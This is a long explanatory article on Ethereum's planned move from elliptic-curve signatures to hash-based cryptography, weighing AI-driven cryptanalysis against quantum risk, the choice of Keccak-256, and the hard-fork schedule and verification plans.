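Nobody knows when a mathematical attack will exist, or whether one ever will, so it helps to think in odds instead of dates. The odds here are invented. Suppose that AI leads to a break with a probability of 2% in each year, and that a quantum computer is certain to break keys from 1 January 2030 but not before. The chance of an AI break within n years is

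1 − 0.98^n.

If developers start at the end of 2026, the risks before they finish are:

| Migration complete at the end of | Chance of an AI break first | Chance of a quantum break first |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4.0% | 0% |
| 2029 | 5.9% | 0% |
| 2030 | 7.8% | 100% |

Finishing the migration in 2028 instead of 2029 reduces the AI risk by 1.9 percentage points, while the quantum risk is zero either way. A quantum computer is a much more certain danger, but it only gives developers a deadline, so the reason to finish earlier is the AI risk.

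If developers miss the deadline by a year, however, the quantum computer matters far more than AI. So the example supports letting AI set the pace only if developers are already on course to finish before 2030. It also leaves out the possibility that someone builds the quantum computer early. If there were a small chance of that in 2029, finishing in 2028 would reduce the quantum risk too.

The risk removed by finishing a year earlier depends almost entirely on the invented 2%. It would be 0.1 percentage points if the odds were 0.1% a year, and 8.1 points if they were 10%. The odds might also rise as AI improves. If they were 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 4% in the third, finishing in two years instead of three would remove 3.9 points.

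Developers also have to weigh this benefit against the risks of hurrying. If a break would cost $100 billion, reducing its probability by 1.9 percentage points is worth about $1.9 billion on average. But if hurrying raises the chance of an equally costly mistake in the new code by more than 1.9 points, Ethereum is safer with the slower schedule.

### Drake's forecast and the foundation's study team

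In the forecast EconoTimes reported, Drake gave a window of 2027 to 2028 but no odds. Even in October, when he talked of months, he gave the industry fairly mild advice, asking it to "calmly begin planning for bunker mode".

He was one of Babbush's co-authors, so he is unlikely to have overlooked quantum computers. But he hasn't published a calculation to support the window, and someone can say that an event could happen by 2028 while thinking it unlikely. A reader who put the chance at 2% a year and one who put it at 20% could both accept his statement.

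Drake also estimates that openly available AI models are about nine months behind the unreleased ones at leading companies. According to EconoTimes, he thinks the gap matters because a company that found an attack on elliptic curves could announce that one exists and withhold the method. Blockchains would then have about nine months to replace their cryptography before people with open models might find the method themselves.

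Nine months would be far too little time for Ethereum to migrate from scratch. The warning would be enough only if developers had nearly finished when it came. Suppose a company made such an announcement in January 2027. By October, people with open models might have caught up, but the official target for the migration would still be two years away, and the mid-2028 date that Drake now gives would be most of a year away.

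The estimate could also be wrong in either direction. Other people might need more than nine months, since a discovery may take luck or expert guidance as well as a good model. But they might also be faster, because they would know from the start that a method exists, which the first discoverers didn't.

Drake ranks RSA first among the major systems that AI might break, ahead of elliptic curves. If he is right, the failure of RSA might serve as a warning for Ethereum. But RSA and elliptic curves depend on different mathematical problems, and one researcher's ranking doesn't guarantee the order of discoveries.

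Drake says a foundation team is using undisclosed AI models to study attacks on elliptic curves. EconoTimes reports this in a single sentence, without naming the team's members, the models or the companies that supplied them. None of the team's results, positive or negative, are public.

Such a team could give the foundation the closest thing to a measure of mathematical progress. If the team tried for months to break secp256k1 and failed, the foundation would have some reason to lower its estimate of the risk, at least until better models appeared. If the team found an attack, the foundation would have to decide whom to tell.

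### What the sceptics say

Birch, who writes about digital money, looked in October for evidence that AI had advanced the mathematics needed to break the cryptography people rely on, and found "some, but not yet where it matters most". Coinbase's head of cryptography had been harsher about Drake's talk of months. Birch's verdict was fair at the time, since HAWK wasn't in use. But the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December do affect cryptography in use, so his verdict no longer holds in general, though it may still be right about Ethereum's account signatures.

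Other experts were more alarmed even before that announcement. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote on 25 November that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". Aaronson is best known for research on quantum computing, so he had no obvious professional reason to play down the quantum threat. But he was inferring what the companies had probably found, and Mowshowitz thinks many of the rumours that followed came from people misreading him.

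The best expert case for moving quickly because of quantum hardware is still the paper by Babbush and colleagues, who include the quantum researcher Craig Gidney and the cryptographer Dan Boneh. They urged blockchains to begin migrating without delay, on quantum grounds alone. They wrote months before the October results, so they weren't comparing the two threats, but their argument doesn't depend on AI breaking any curve. CIRG's cryptographers also recommended migrating on quantum grounds, a week after the foundation had put AI first.

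A sceptic could reasonably add that nobody can estimate the chance of a mathematical break, because there are no similar cases from which to calculate it. The chance may even be zero, since a fast method may not exist. The example assumes 2% only to show what would follow. Yet developers who ignore the risk are in effect assuming it is zero, which they can't justify either. The foundation had already faced this problem with quantum computers, and chose an early planning date while admitting that most credible estimates were later. It can treat AI the same way, provided it doesn't present a precaution as a forecast.

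Treating AI and quantum computers as separate threats is also a problem, because AI may help people build quantum computers sooner. Babbush and colleagues note that researchers already use AI to search for better ways of correcting quantum errors. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to reduce the quantum computing resources needed for the main step in an attack on secp256k1. Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, launched it in May. In about eight weeks, more than 100 participants, many using AI coding agents, made over 400 accepted improvements.

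Guang and colleagues report that entrants had cut the competition's main measure of resource use by 86% by late November. That measure multiplies the number of logical qubits by the number of Toffoli gates, so the reduction doesn't mean the machine would be 86% smaller. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) adds that the results leave out physical error correction and are not a full version of Shor's algorithm. People affiliated with the Ethereum Foundation were among the contributors.

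AI can therefore shorten the wait for a quantum attack without finding a new attack that runs on ordinary computers. This makes it harder to say that AI is a more urgent risk than quantum hardware, since some of the quantum risk is now also a risk from AI. There is still a difference in timing, because even with a good design, somebody has to manufacture the qubits, connect them and keep them working, which takes longer than 60 hours.

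The most hopeful objection is that responsible companies would warn everyone before an attack became public. Google's researchers set an example in March when they withheld the designs behind their new estimate but published a cryptographic proof that they had them. This let outsiders check the estimate without learning the method. Drake imagines a similar disclosure for a future attack on elliptic curves.

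But the secret didn't last long. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* records that an independent design needing similar resources appeared openly in June, about three months later. Matching an improvement to a known algorithm is probably easier than rediscovering an unknown one, so this doesn't refute Drake's nine months, but it does suggest that developers shouldn't count on them.

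On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the blockchain Cardano, said he had received a briefing on Anthropic's lattice paper and posted a hash of its title. According to Mowshowitz's timeline, someone had recovered the title by the next morning, about 11 hours before Anthropic published the paper. Knowing the title didn't help anyone break anything, but its recovery shows how hard it is to keep even a small secret under embargo when many people have a reason to guess.

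Even a well-handled warning helps only people who can move their money to safety. Users of Tornado Cash could withdraw their money after the foundation's warning about BN254, but owners of ordinary Ethereum accounts would have to keep relying on ECDSA until developers had built a replacement. Moving to a fresh address would protect them only until they next spent from it.

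## Why does the foundation want to replace elliptic curves with hash functions?

The foundation's researchers want to replace ECDSA with hash-based signatures because they expect new mathematics to help an attacker less against a hash function than against a scheme with algebraic structure, such as a lattice scheme. The prospect of AI finding such mathematics therefore affects their choice of replacement as well as their timetable. If quantum computers were the only worry, lattice schemes would be the obvious choice, since NIST has already standardized some and their signatures are fairly small. Hash-based signatures are larger and much harder to merge.

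The preference for hash functions is older than the worry about AI. BeInCrypto's *ethereum quantum computing threat* reports that Drake was already proposing hash-based cryptography for the whole base layer in July 2025.

### What algebraic structure offers an attacker

Anyone can add two points on an elliptic curve. If Alice's public key is aG and Bob's is bG, their sum is (a + b)G, the public key for the sum of their private keys. Software uses this property to merge BLS signatures by adding them. But the same relations between keys also give mathematicians a structure they can try to exploit. Shor's algorithm exploits structures of this kind, according to the Ethereum project's page *quantum resistance*.

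A hash function has no such rule, so knowing the hashes of a and b doesn't help anyone work out the hash of a + b. Keccak-256 scrambles a block of 1,600 bits in 24 rounds of simple operations. Its designers chose these operations to leave no usable pattern.

Lattices have structure, since adding two lattice points gives another lattice point. The lattices used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA have extra regularity, which was the subject of Anthropic's November result.

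The best evidence for the researchers' view comes from July, when Anthropic published attacks on both types of design in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack on HAWK, the lattice signature scheme, exploited a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had noticed, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) adds that the attack reduced the security of a larger version of HAWK from the intended 128 bits to at most 108, and perhaps to 81.

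The other target was AES-128, which scrambles data in rounds much as a hash function does. Claude Mythos Preview made an existing attack on seven of the cipher's ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still impractical. The model found no attack on the full cipher, which Aumasson thinks may be the more significant result.

This comparison favours designs without algebraic structure, but it partly reflects the designs' ages, since cryptographers had studied AES for more than 25 years and HAWK for only a few. Anthropic also said the attack on HAWK doesn't extend to lattice cryptography in general.

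### The case for lattices

Lattice signatures take up less space than hash-based ones. The smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, against 7,856 for the smallest version of its hash-based standard, SLH-DSA. Size matters on a blockchain because thousands of computers have to download and check the signatures.

Lattice schemes have also been used more in practice. NIST finished its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* lists AWS and Cloudflare among the companies that have deployed post-quantum key exchange. Engineers have therefore had time to find mistakes in widely used lattice software, although mostly in encryption rather than signatures.

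Hash functions can't replace lattices everywhere, either. Nobody knows a practical way for two computers that have never communicated to agree on a secret key using a hash function alone. A participant in *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH* points out that Ethereum's nodes, the computers on its network, encrypt their connections to each other and will need new methods for this. A lattice scheme such as ML-KEM would be a natural choice. If it were broken, an attacker might read network traffic, but the break wouldn't let them sign anyone's transactions.

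EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* (2026) reported in October that Buterin supports the hash-based plan without ruling out lattices. The March plan also left room for lattices. Particle News' *ethereum launches post quantum security hub with roadmap to 2029* mentions a built-in function for vector arithmetic that would help Ethereum check quantum-safe signatures from accounts. Lattice signatures consist largely of vector arithmetic, which hash-based signatures hardly need.

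The choice depends on how seriously one takes the danger from new mathematics. Someone who thinks that danger is remote could reasonably object to signatures three times as large.

### How to sign with a hash function

Leslie Lamport described the simplest hash-based signature in 1979. It works like this:

1. The signer creates 256 pairs of random 32-byte secrets. In each pair, one secret stands for 0 and the other for 1.
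2. The signer hashes all 512 secrets and publishes the hashes as the public key.
3. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to get 256 bits. For each bit, the signer reveals the secret that stands for its value and keeps the other one hidden.
4. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the message, hashing each revealed secret and comparing the results with the public key.

Suppose the message hash had only three bits, 101. The signer would reveal the secret for 1 from the first pair, for 0 from the second and for 1 from the third. To turn this into a signature on 100, a forger would need the secret for 0 from the third pair. Only its hash is public, so the forger would have to reverse the hash function.

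A full signature contains 256 secrets of 32 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes, and the public key is twice as large, at 16,384 bytes. An ECDSA signature takes about 65 bytes.

The signer can also use each key only once. Two signatures with the same key reveal both secrets in about half of the pairs, and four reveal both in about seven eighths.

### Smaller signatures and reusable keys

Robert Winternitz suggested using hash chains to shrink the signature. The signer hashes a secret repeatedly, say 256 times, and publishes only the last value. To sign the number 100, the signer reveals the value after 100 steps. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* explains that a verifier then hashes that value 156 more times and checks that the result matches the published value. One 32-byte value signs a number from 0 to 255, which takes eight values in Lamport's scheme.

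Anyone who sees step 100 of a chain can hash it once more to get step 101, so the signer also signs a checksum that falls whenever a number in the message rises. A forger who raised a number would have to lower the checksum, which means going backwards along a chain.

Longer chains make signatures smaller but take more work to check:

| Method | Values revealed | Signature size | Average hashes to check |
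|---|---|---|---|
| Two secrets per bit | 256 | 8,192 bytes | 256 |
| Chains of 16 steps | 67 | 2,144 bytes | About 570 |
| Chains of 256 steps | 34 | 1,088 bytes | About 4,500 |

Each of these keys still works only once. Ralph Merkle solved this by combining many one-time keys in a hash tree. With eight keys, the signer hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then one. That last value, the root, is the only public key anyone needs to store. Each signature includes a one-time signature and three other hashes from the tree, which let a verifier calculate the root and confirm that the one-time key belongs to the tree.

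The tree adds little to the signature's size because each extra hash doubles the number of keys. A tree with about a million (2^20) keys adds 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A validator currently votes once every 6.4 minutes, so a tree of this size would last it about 13 years. With 16-step chains, the whole signature would be 2,784 bytes, close to the roughly 3,000 bytes that Particle News reports for a hash-based validator signature.

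This design, called XMSS, suits validators because the protocol can assign one key to each voting period. The software must never sign two different votes with the same key, which could happen if someone restores an old backup. Ethereum already penalizes contradictory votes, but under XMSS, reusing a key this way could also help an attacker forge signatures.

Ordinary users would find it harder to keep count of the keys they have used, since they may have the same wallet on a phone and a laptop. The SPHINCS family of signatures avoids the problem by using a structure so large that the wallet can pick a key at random with little risk of repeating one. The keys at the bottom of the structure also tolerate a few repeats. This design makes the signatures larger.

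Accounts can already use such signatures through smart contracts. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and *SPHINCS minus* describes a version that costs about 150,000 gas to check, about seven times the 21,000 gas traditionally charged for a plain transfer of ether. Variants that use Keccak and limit how many times a key can sign are meant to lower the cost further.

### Merging signatures with leanVM

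BLS can merge 10,000 signatures into about 96 bytes. The same number of hash-based signatures would take up about 30 megabytes, and they lack the structure needed to add them together. With a million validators, about 31,000 vote in each 12-second slot, so every node would have to receive more than 90 megabytes of hash-based signatures per slot.

The foundation's answer is leanVM, software that runs a program and produces a SNARK showing that it ran correctly. Here the program checks a long list of signatures. One computer does all the checking, and the others verify only the short proof. In outline:

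1. The prover, the computer that creates the proof, records every step of the checking in a large table.
2. It stretches the table with an error-correcting code, so that changing one entry changes a large share of the stretched version.
3. It puts the stretched table in a hash tree and publishes the root, after which it can't change an entry without changing the root.
4. It hashes the root to decide which entries to reveal, so it can't choose convenient ones.
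5. Other computers check that the revealed entries belong to the tree and follow the rules.

If every false table broke the rules in at least half of the places that could be checked, one random check would miss the fraud at most half the time, and 128 independent checks would all miss it with a probability of at most 1 in 2^128. Real systems use more efficient tests. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026) says leanVM now includes one called WHIR. None of these tests require elliptic curves, and a SNARK based on curves would bring back the weakness that developers are trying to remove.

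Creating these proofs takes more computing power than checking them. *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a draft proposal under which nodes with enough power could volunteer to create them. According to the draft, this risks leaving the work to the few operators who own powerful hardware. They couldn't forge votes, but the network would depend on them to deliver the proofs on time.

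A separate draft, EIP-8288, does something similar for users' transactions. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-8288 Draft Omits leanPCS From Signature Plan* (2026) explains that nodes would check signatures from many transactions together, then create one proof for each block. The draft specifies a signature scheme called leanSPHINCS but doesn't yet have a reference implementation.

KZG commitments need a different replacement. Before publishing rollup data, the publisher extends it so that others can rebuild all of it from a part. KZG's algebra guarantees that the extension is consistent with the original data. A hash tree commits the publisher to the data but doesn't guarantee this consistency, so the publisher has to add a proof. In return, Ethereum no longer depends on a secret number, as it does with KZG.

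| What it protects | Now | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transactions | ECDSA | leanSPHINCS signatures, with one proof per block |
| Validators' votes | BLS | leanXMSS signatures, merged in leanVM |
| Rollup data | KZG | Hash-based commitments, with a proof that the data is consistent |

### Why Poseidon lost

Because leanVM has to prove millions of hash calculations, the choice of hash function affects how fast Ethereum can run. For years the foundation favoured Poseidon, which cryptographers designed to make such proofs easier. Ordinary hash functions shuffle individual bits, which is awkward for many proof systems, while Poseidon does arithmetic on large numbers and produces much simpler equations.

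Those equations are also Poseidon's main weakness. Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm "Poseidon"* explains that attackers try to exploit its mathematical structure, and that researchers are still learning how well it resists them. So Poseidon, though a hash function, has some of the disadvantages that made the foundation wary of elliptic curves.

In January the foundation was still offering a $1 million prize for work on Poseidon's security. In February two researchers at ETH Zurich published a result on the newer version, Poseidon2. According to *Poseidon Initiative 2026* (Khovratovich, 2026), the result substantially eroded Poseidon2's safety margin but did not break the recommended settings. The foundation's Poseidon team went back to the older version.

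By August the foundation had given up on both for Ethereum's base layer. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (2026) reports that Drake called the work an eight-year, eight-figure "rabbit hole". Nobody had published a practical break of the full function with recommended settings. The decision came two months before the 3SUM and 3-SAT results, so those results can't explain it.

Poseidon's speed advantage had also shrunk. On 29 July, the Flock paper reported much faster proofs for ordinary hash functions. According to COIN360, Flock can prove about 82,000 BLAKE3 operations a second on a single core of an Apple M4 Max processor, compared with 42,000 for SHA-256 and 30,000 for Keccak. These counts make Keccak look slower than it is on long inputs, because one Keccak-256 operation takes in up to 136 bytes and the others take 64.

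### Keccak-256 and its rivals

In "PQAI #1", the foundation's researchers compared Keccak-256 with Poseidon, Poseidon2, BLAKE2, BLAKE3 and SHA-256. They preferred Keccak-256 because they wanted a hash function with a long public record of attempted attacks and, in a passage Danga quotes, "a security margin wide enough that breaking the hash would require completely new cryptanalysis".

Cryptographers often measure that margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The Keccak Team, the function's designers, say the best collision attack reaches 6 rounds. A collision is a pair of inputs with the same hash. Peergos' *Reasons to prefer blake3 over sha256* gives figures for two rivals:

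| Hash function | Rounds in full | Rounds attacked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak-256 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| BLAKE3 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| SHA-256 | 64 | 31 | 48% |

The shares are only a rough guide. A round of one function isn't equivalent to a round of another, and Peergos, unlike the Keccak Team, counts only feasible attacks. Each source also favours a particular function.

BLAKE3 was the strongest rival on speed. Danga reports that it reaches about 2.2 million operations a second on a machine with 16 virtual processors, while leanVM can prove more than 500,000 Keccak operations a second on the researchers' target hardware. The researchers rejected BLAKE3 because it has had little cryptanalysis and has only seven rounds.

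Research on BLAKE offers some support for the security of BLAKE3, which descends from it. BLAKE was a finalist in the competition that Keccak won, and Peergos notes that NIST found the analysis of BLAKE deeper than that of Keccak. But BLAKE3 has fewer rounds than its predecessors, so the older work doesn't settle how safe it is. BLAKE2 has 10 or 12 rounds, depending on the version, which gives it a wider safety margin but makes it slower.

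Cryptographers disagree about how many rounds a hash function needs. Aumasson, who helped design the BLAKE family, argued in *Too Much Crypto* that many designs have more than they need. He estimated that all Bitcoin miners at the time would have needed about 2^38 (275 billion) years to do the 2^128 operations for a SHA-256 collision. The foundation wants the extra rounds as protection against attacks nobody has found yet, though they would be unnecessary if only known attacks mattered. This protection makes more sense if AI is about to speed up the search for new attacks.

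SHA-256 is faster than Keccak in ordinary use. Ethereum already has both, so neither choice would require developers to add a third general-purpose hash function. SHA-256 has the longer history, but by the figures above, attacks reach nearly half of its rounds. Keccak Team's *Strengths of Keccak* says Keccak should meet its security claim even with half its rounds.

Keccak-256 differs slightly from the official standard, SHA3-256. When NIST standardized Keccak as SHA-3, it changed the padding, the extra bits that fill out the last block of input. Monero's *Keccak-256 Hash Function* says this is the only difference, so research on one applies to the other. Their outputs differ, however, and an organization that must use certified algorithms might need a separate version.

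The researchers accepted a loss of speed. Checking a validator signature takes about 600 hashes with the 16-step chains and million-key tree described above. At 500,000 Keccak operations a second, one machine could prove about 800 signatures a second, but a million validators produce about 2,600 a second. Several machines would have to share the work, or developers would have to use a signature scheme that needs fewer hashes.

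### Relying on one function

If developers adopt the recommendation, a serious break of Keccak-256 could affect accounts, validators and rollup data together. But such a break would already be a disaster, because Ethereum uses the function for addresses and for its record of balances. Removing elliptic curves would leave one fewer kind of cryptography that attackers could break.

Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year there is a 2% chance that someone breaks the curves and, independently, a 0.1% chance that someone breaks Keccak. Ethereum relies on both today, so its risk would be about 2.1%. If it relied on Keccak alone, the risk would be 0.1%. If it used a different hash function for signatures, with the same 0.1% chance of a break, the risk would be about 0.2%, because Ethereum would still need Keccak for everything else.

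Requiring both a hash-based and a lattice signature on each transaction would make forgery harder, since a forger would have to break both. But it would make transactions larger, and it wouldn't protect the record of balances if Keccak failed.

Past failures suggest that a weakened hash function can still be useful for some purposes. In 2004, researchers published collisions (different inputs with the same output) for the hash function MD5, but more than twenty years later nobody has published a practical way to find an input that matches a given MD5 output. Well-designed hash-based signatures depend mainly on the difficulty of finding such an input. The hash trees inside SNARKs need resistance to collisions, so a weakened hash function would probably endanger the merged proofs before it endangered users' keys.

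AI can also study Keccak. Aumasson predicts in his title that language models won't break symmetric cryptography, the field that includes hash functions and ciphers like AES, but he expects them to find errors in published attacks and security proofs. He wrote that in July, before the 3SUM and 3-SAT results. The AES result gives his prediction some support, although it also shows that a model can improve on human attacks against a design with little algebraic structure.

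Developers can at least track the number of Keccak rounds that attacks can break. If it rose from 6 to 12, they would know that the safety margin was shrinking while the full function was still safe. The Ethereum Foundation also plans for cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one scheme without redesigning everything around it. That would help with signatures and proofs, but replacing Keccak in addresses and the record of balances would be a much bigger job.

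## How has the schedule changed, and can the work be done safely in time?

In early December 2026, the foundation's published deadline was still December 2029. Several earlier dates were also circulating, and they covered different amounts of work:

| Date | Where it comes from | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Ethlabs' pqai27 proposal | Protecting validators and account access | Proposal |
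| Mid-2028 | Drake, reported on 1 December | Upgrades to resist quantum computers and AI | Rests on Drake's word |
| December 2028 | Drake at Devcon on 3 November | The full post-quantum and post-AI transition, apart from wallets | Personal hope |
| December 2029 | The foundation's September roadmap | Quantum resistance for transactions, validators and rollup data | Official, with a review due in January 2027 |

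EconoTimes describes pqai27 as a proposal to make these defences the main security priority for 2027, though the name could be read as a promise to finish them that year.

Drake's hope of December 2028 is broader than the foundation's target because it includes post-AI work, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake’s Broader 2028 Hope* (2026). It doesn't include moving users' wallets, as Maldonado (2026) notes in *Ethereum apunta a diciembre de 2028 para su salto postcuántico*. The foundation's target, which concerns the protocol, seems to exclude this too. Ethereum could therefore meet either deadline while many accounts still relied on ECDSA.

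The status of the mid-2028 date is less clear. Drake said the foundation had moved its target to mid-2028 and might move faster still. EconoTimes calls that date the foundation's "stated target" but cites only Drake. He is well placed to know about internal plans, so the date may be right, but the foundation's own roadmap gives 2029.

Even that date is only the foundation's official goal. Developers schedule hard forks one at a time, so they have no binding date for the whole migration. The January review could make an earlier date official within weeks.

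### Which hard forks carry the work

The next upgrade is Glamsterdam, followed by Hegotá. Later hard forks have only provisional names, I*, J*, K* and L*. In September, the Ethereum Foundation divided the post-quantum work among them like this:

| Hard fork | Main post-quantum work |
|---|---|
| Hegotá | Frame Transactions, which let accounts adopt new signature schemes |
| I* | A registry of validators' new public keys |
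| J* | Hash-based user transactions, a replacement for KZG and a stopgap for validators |
| K* | None of the main pieces, unless developers swap K* with L* |
| L* | Hash-based votes for validators, which complete the migration |

After J*, Ethereum would have what the foundation calls minimum viable protection. The network should be able to keep running even if someone could break its elliptic-curve cryptography, but with weaker guarantees that researchers are still defining. Blocks would regain the full protection of finality only once validators could vote with hash-based signatures.

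The foundation calculated that shipping Glamsterdam in December 2026 and L* in December 2029 would allow an average of 7.2 months per hard fork, and called that schedule "quite aggressive". Developers have since missed that Glamsterdam date.

In July, Kim (2026) reported in *Post-Quantum EIPs for Hegota* that a new test network had exposed bugs in several clients and that the risk of delay was high. By September, developers had missed one date for Sepolia, a public test network, and had four unresolved problems on their private test networks, according to Daodu (2026) in *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Slipped Again. Sepolia Now Targets October 6*. In November, they postponed Glamsterdam to 2027 at the earliest. *Ethereum Upgrade Delayed to 2027. Are 15,000 Contracts at Risk?* (2026) says the delay would give application teams more time. Replacing the signature scheme will affect more applications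 than Glamsterdam does, so developers may again be asked for more time.

Suppose Glamsterdam ships in March 2027, a date chosen only for illustration. The table shows how many months developers would then have for each later hard fork:

| Deadline | If I* finishes the work | If J* does | If K* does | If L* does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.8 | 3 |
| December 2028 | 10.5 | 7 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
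| December 2029 | 16.5 | 11 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

The four upgrades after the Merge took 7, 11, 14 and 7 months, or just under 10 on average. Glamsterdam will have taken at least 13 months. At the average pace, by December 2029 developers could reach the minimum protection planned for J*, but not the full protection planned for L*. To complete L* by mid-2028, they would have to ship a hard fork every three months.

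The mid-2028 target therefore makes sense only if developers move the work into earlier hard forks, which seems to be the plan. On 2 December, EconoTimes reported that the replacement of ECDSA, BLS and KZG was now targeted for I*, and that developers might move it up to Hegotá. It said they could do so "by increasing FOCIL", which is puzzling because FOCIL is a separate feature that competes for the same developers' time.

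Putting everything into I* would reduce the number of releases without reducing the amount of new code. It would also make testing harder, because features can interfere with each other. Two new features have one possible pairwise interaction, four have six, and eight have 28.

The September plan also had a good reason to open the validators' registry before J*. To create a new key, an operator has to access offline storage and handle the validator's most sensitive secrets. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* therefore separates registering a key from using it, so that operators can do this work without deadline pressure.

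The network could handle registrations quickly. Ethereum produces 7,200 blocks a day, so fewer than two registrations per block would enrol a million validators in three months. Getting operators to register carefully is the slow part. If I* included both the registry and the new votes, developers could still program a delay between them, but the delay would use up some of the time before the deadline.

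### What has to give way

Developers had 62 proposals to consider for Hegotá. They have scheduled two main ones, FOCIL and EIP-8141, the Frame Transaction proposal. (An EIP is an Ethereum Improvement Proposal.)

FOCIL (fork-choice enforced inclusion lists) is meant to prevent censorship. A few specialized companies assemble most Ethereum blocks and could leave out transactions they dislike. Under FOCIL, several validators would each list transactions that the next block must include, and the other validators would reject a block that omitted them.

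Frame Transactions (EIP-8141) matter more for the migration. The protocol currently requires ECDSA for an ordinary account's transactions. EIP-8141 would let an account set its own rules for what counts as a valid authorization, so developers wouldn't need a hard fork for each new signature scheme. Two smaller proposals would let an existing account become a full smart-contract account, then stop its old key from authorizing anything. The second step is essential because a hash-based signature doesn't protect an account that still accepts signatures from the old key. With both proposals, an owner could replace the key without changing address.

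In September the foundation also wanted Hegotá to include two proposals for private transactions. One would let many people send from a shared address without holding up each other's payments, and the other would extend FOCIL's protection to private transactions. The foundation argued that privacy and resistance to censorship are as much a part of Ethereum's purpose as security. If so, there is a reason to keep these features even when time is short, because a network that postpones them for every new threat may never get them.

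FOCIL could also help with the migration by making it harder for block builders to keep out a transaction that moves an account to a new key. The foundation says its work on proofs of execution, planned for K*, helps too, because it is producing verification tools and checked cryptographic components that the post-quantum work needs.

The clearest sacrifice so far is Quick Slots, a proposal to shorten the 12-second slots in which validators produce blocks, which Ethlabs withdrew. Shorter slots would have left less time to send large hash-based signatures around the network and merge them. Postponing the idea avoids that problem and saves the time needed to write the code.

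Little else may be left to cut from the validators' side of Hegotá. The foundation had already said in September that its appetite for additions beyond FOCIL was "close to zero" unless they helped with post-quantum work. Further cuts would have to come from FOCIL itself, the privacy proposals or later hard forks.

Client teams have committed people's time to the work, but this doesn't amount to a promise to finish in 2028 or 2029. Developers have given FOCIL and Frame Transactions the status "scheduled for inclusion", the last of three stages on the way to a release, though the foundation warns that this is no substitute for working code. *A more secure Ethereum* says that more than ten client teams take part in weekly post-quantum test networks. Consensys has also announced plans to strengthen its clients.

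### Moving faster without shipping more bugs

The foundation acknowledges that faster development "makes it easier to ship bugs". AI makes those bugs more dangerous because it is good at finding them, and attackers can start searching new code as soon as developers publish it. That is a reason to spend longer testing, even though the possibility of an AI attack on elliptic curves is a reason to finish sooner.

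A mistake in the replacement could do as much damage as a break of the elliptic curves. If a client wrongly accepted some invalid hash-based signatures, a thief might be able to empty accounts without any mathematical advance. That is why the Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team has warned against rushing.

That risk is easier to contain for accounts than for validators. Users can adopt a new signature scheme gradually, so an early bug would affect only those who had switched. An account with programmable rules could also require both an ECDSA signature and a hash-based one for a while. If a bug let a thief forge the hash-based signature, the thief still couldn't steal from the account as long as ECDSA was secure. But a bug that made the client reject valid signatures could still lock the owner out.

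Validators can't switch one at a time in the same way, because they all have to agree on which votes count. The foundation therefore plans to harden the validators' cryptography before release and wait for a complete design. This makes their part of the work the hardest to speed up.

The foundation has doubled its protocol security team, which should help with review. But reviewers must also handle a growing number of AI-assisted bug reports, and new staff need time to learn the code. There are still few people who understand both the cryptography and the clients.

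Test networks catch problems that reviewers miss, especially when different clients have to work together. They can also delay a release, as they did with Glamsterdam. Under the foundation's process, a poor result can send a feature back to research, so developers can follow the process only if they are willing to miss a deadline. Test networks also have limits. Their ether has no value, so thieves have little reason to attack them, and a small network doesn't show how home computers would cope with a million validators' signatures.

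### What formal verification can guarantee

Drake has promised end-to-end formal verification of each part of the replacement, according to EconoTimes. This is the most ambitious of the safety measures, because a proof can cover cases that testing cannot reach.

Consider a function that takes a public key, a message and a signature, and answers "valid" or "invalid". Even if each of the three were only 32 bytes long, there would be 2^768 possible inputs. Testers can try billions of them and still miss the one that causes a mistake. With formal verification:

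1. Developers write a specification, a precise mathematical definition of when a signature is valid.
2. They, or an AI system, write a proof that the function gives the answer required by the specification for every possible input.
3. A small, well-tested program checks each step of the proof.

If the check succeeds, the function matches the specification on every input. Either a person or an AI can write the proof, because the checker accepts only valid steps. "End-to-end" should mean that the proof extends from the mathematical definition of the scheme to the code that computers run. Otherwise the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could introduce a bug that the proof doesn't cover.

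The guarantee covers only what the specification states. If the specification omits the rule that a one-time key must not sign two messages, a program that reuses keys can pass. Something like this happened with WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had proved a central part of it secure, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that worked anyway. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover what happens when a device installs the same encryption key again.

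Formal verification also cannot show that Keccak-256 is hard to reverse. Cryptographers can prove that anyone who can forge signatures in a certain hash-based scheme can also break the hash function, and a computer can check that proof. But they need cryptanalysis to judge whether someone can break the hash function. A proof about a program also usually leaves out the hardware, the user's backups and the website that asks the user to sign.

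AI could make the proofs much easier to write. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that writing long formal proofs is no longer the obstacle it used to be. People still have to decide what the code should do and check that the specification describes it correctly. Any late design change may also require new proofs, which is another reason to settle the design early.

### Too late or too early?

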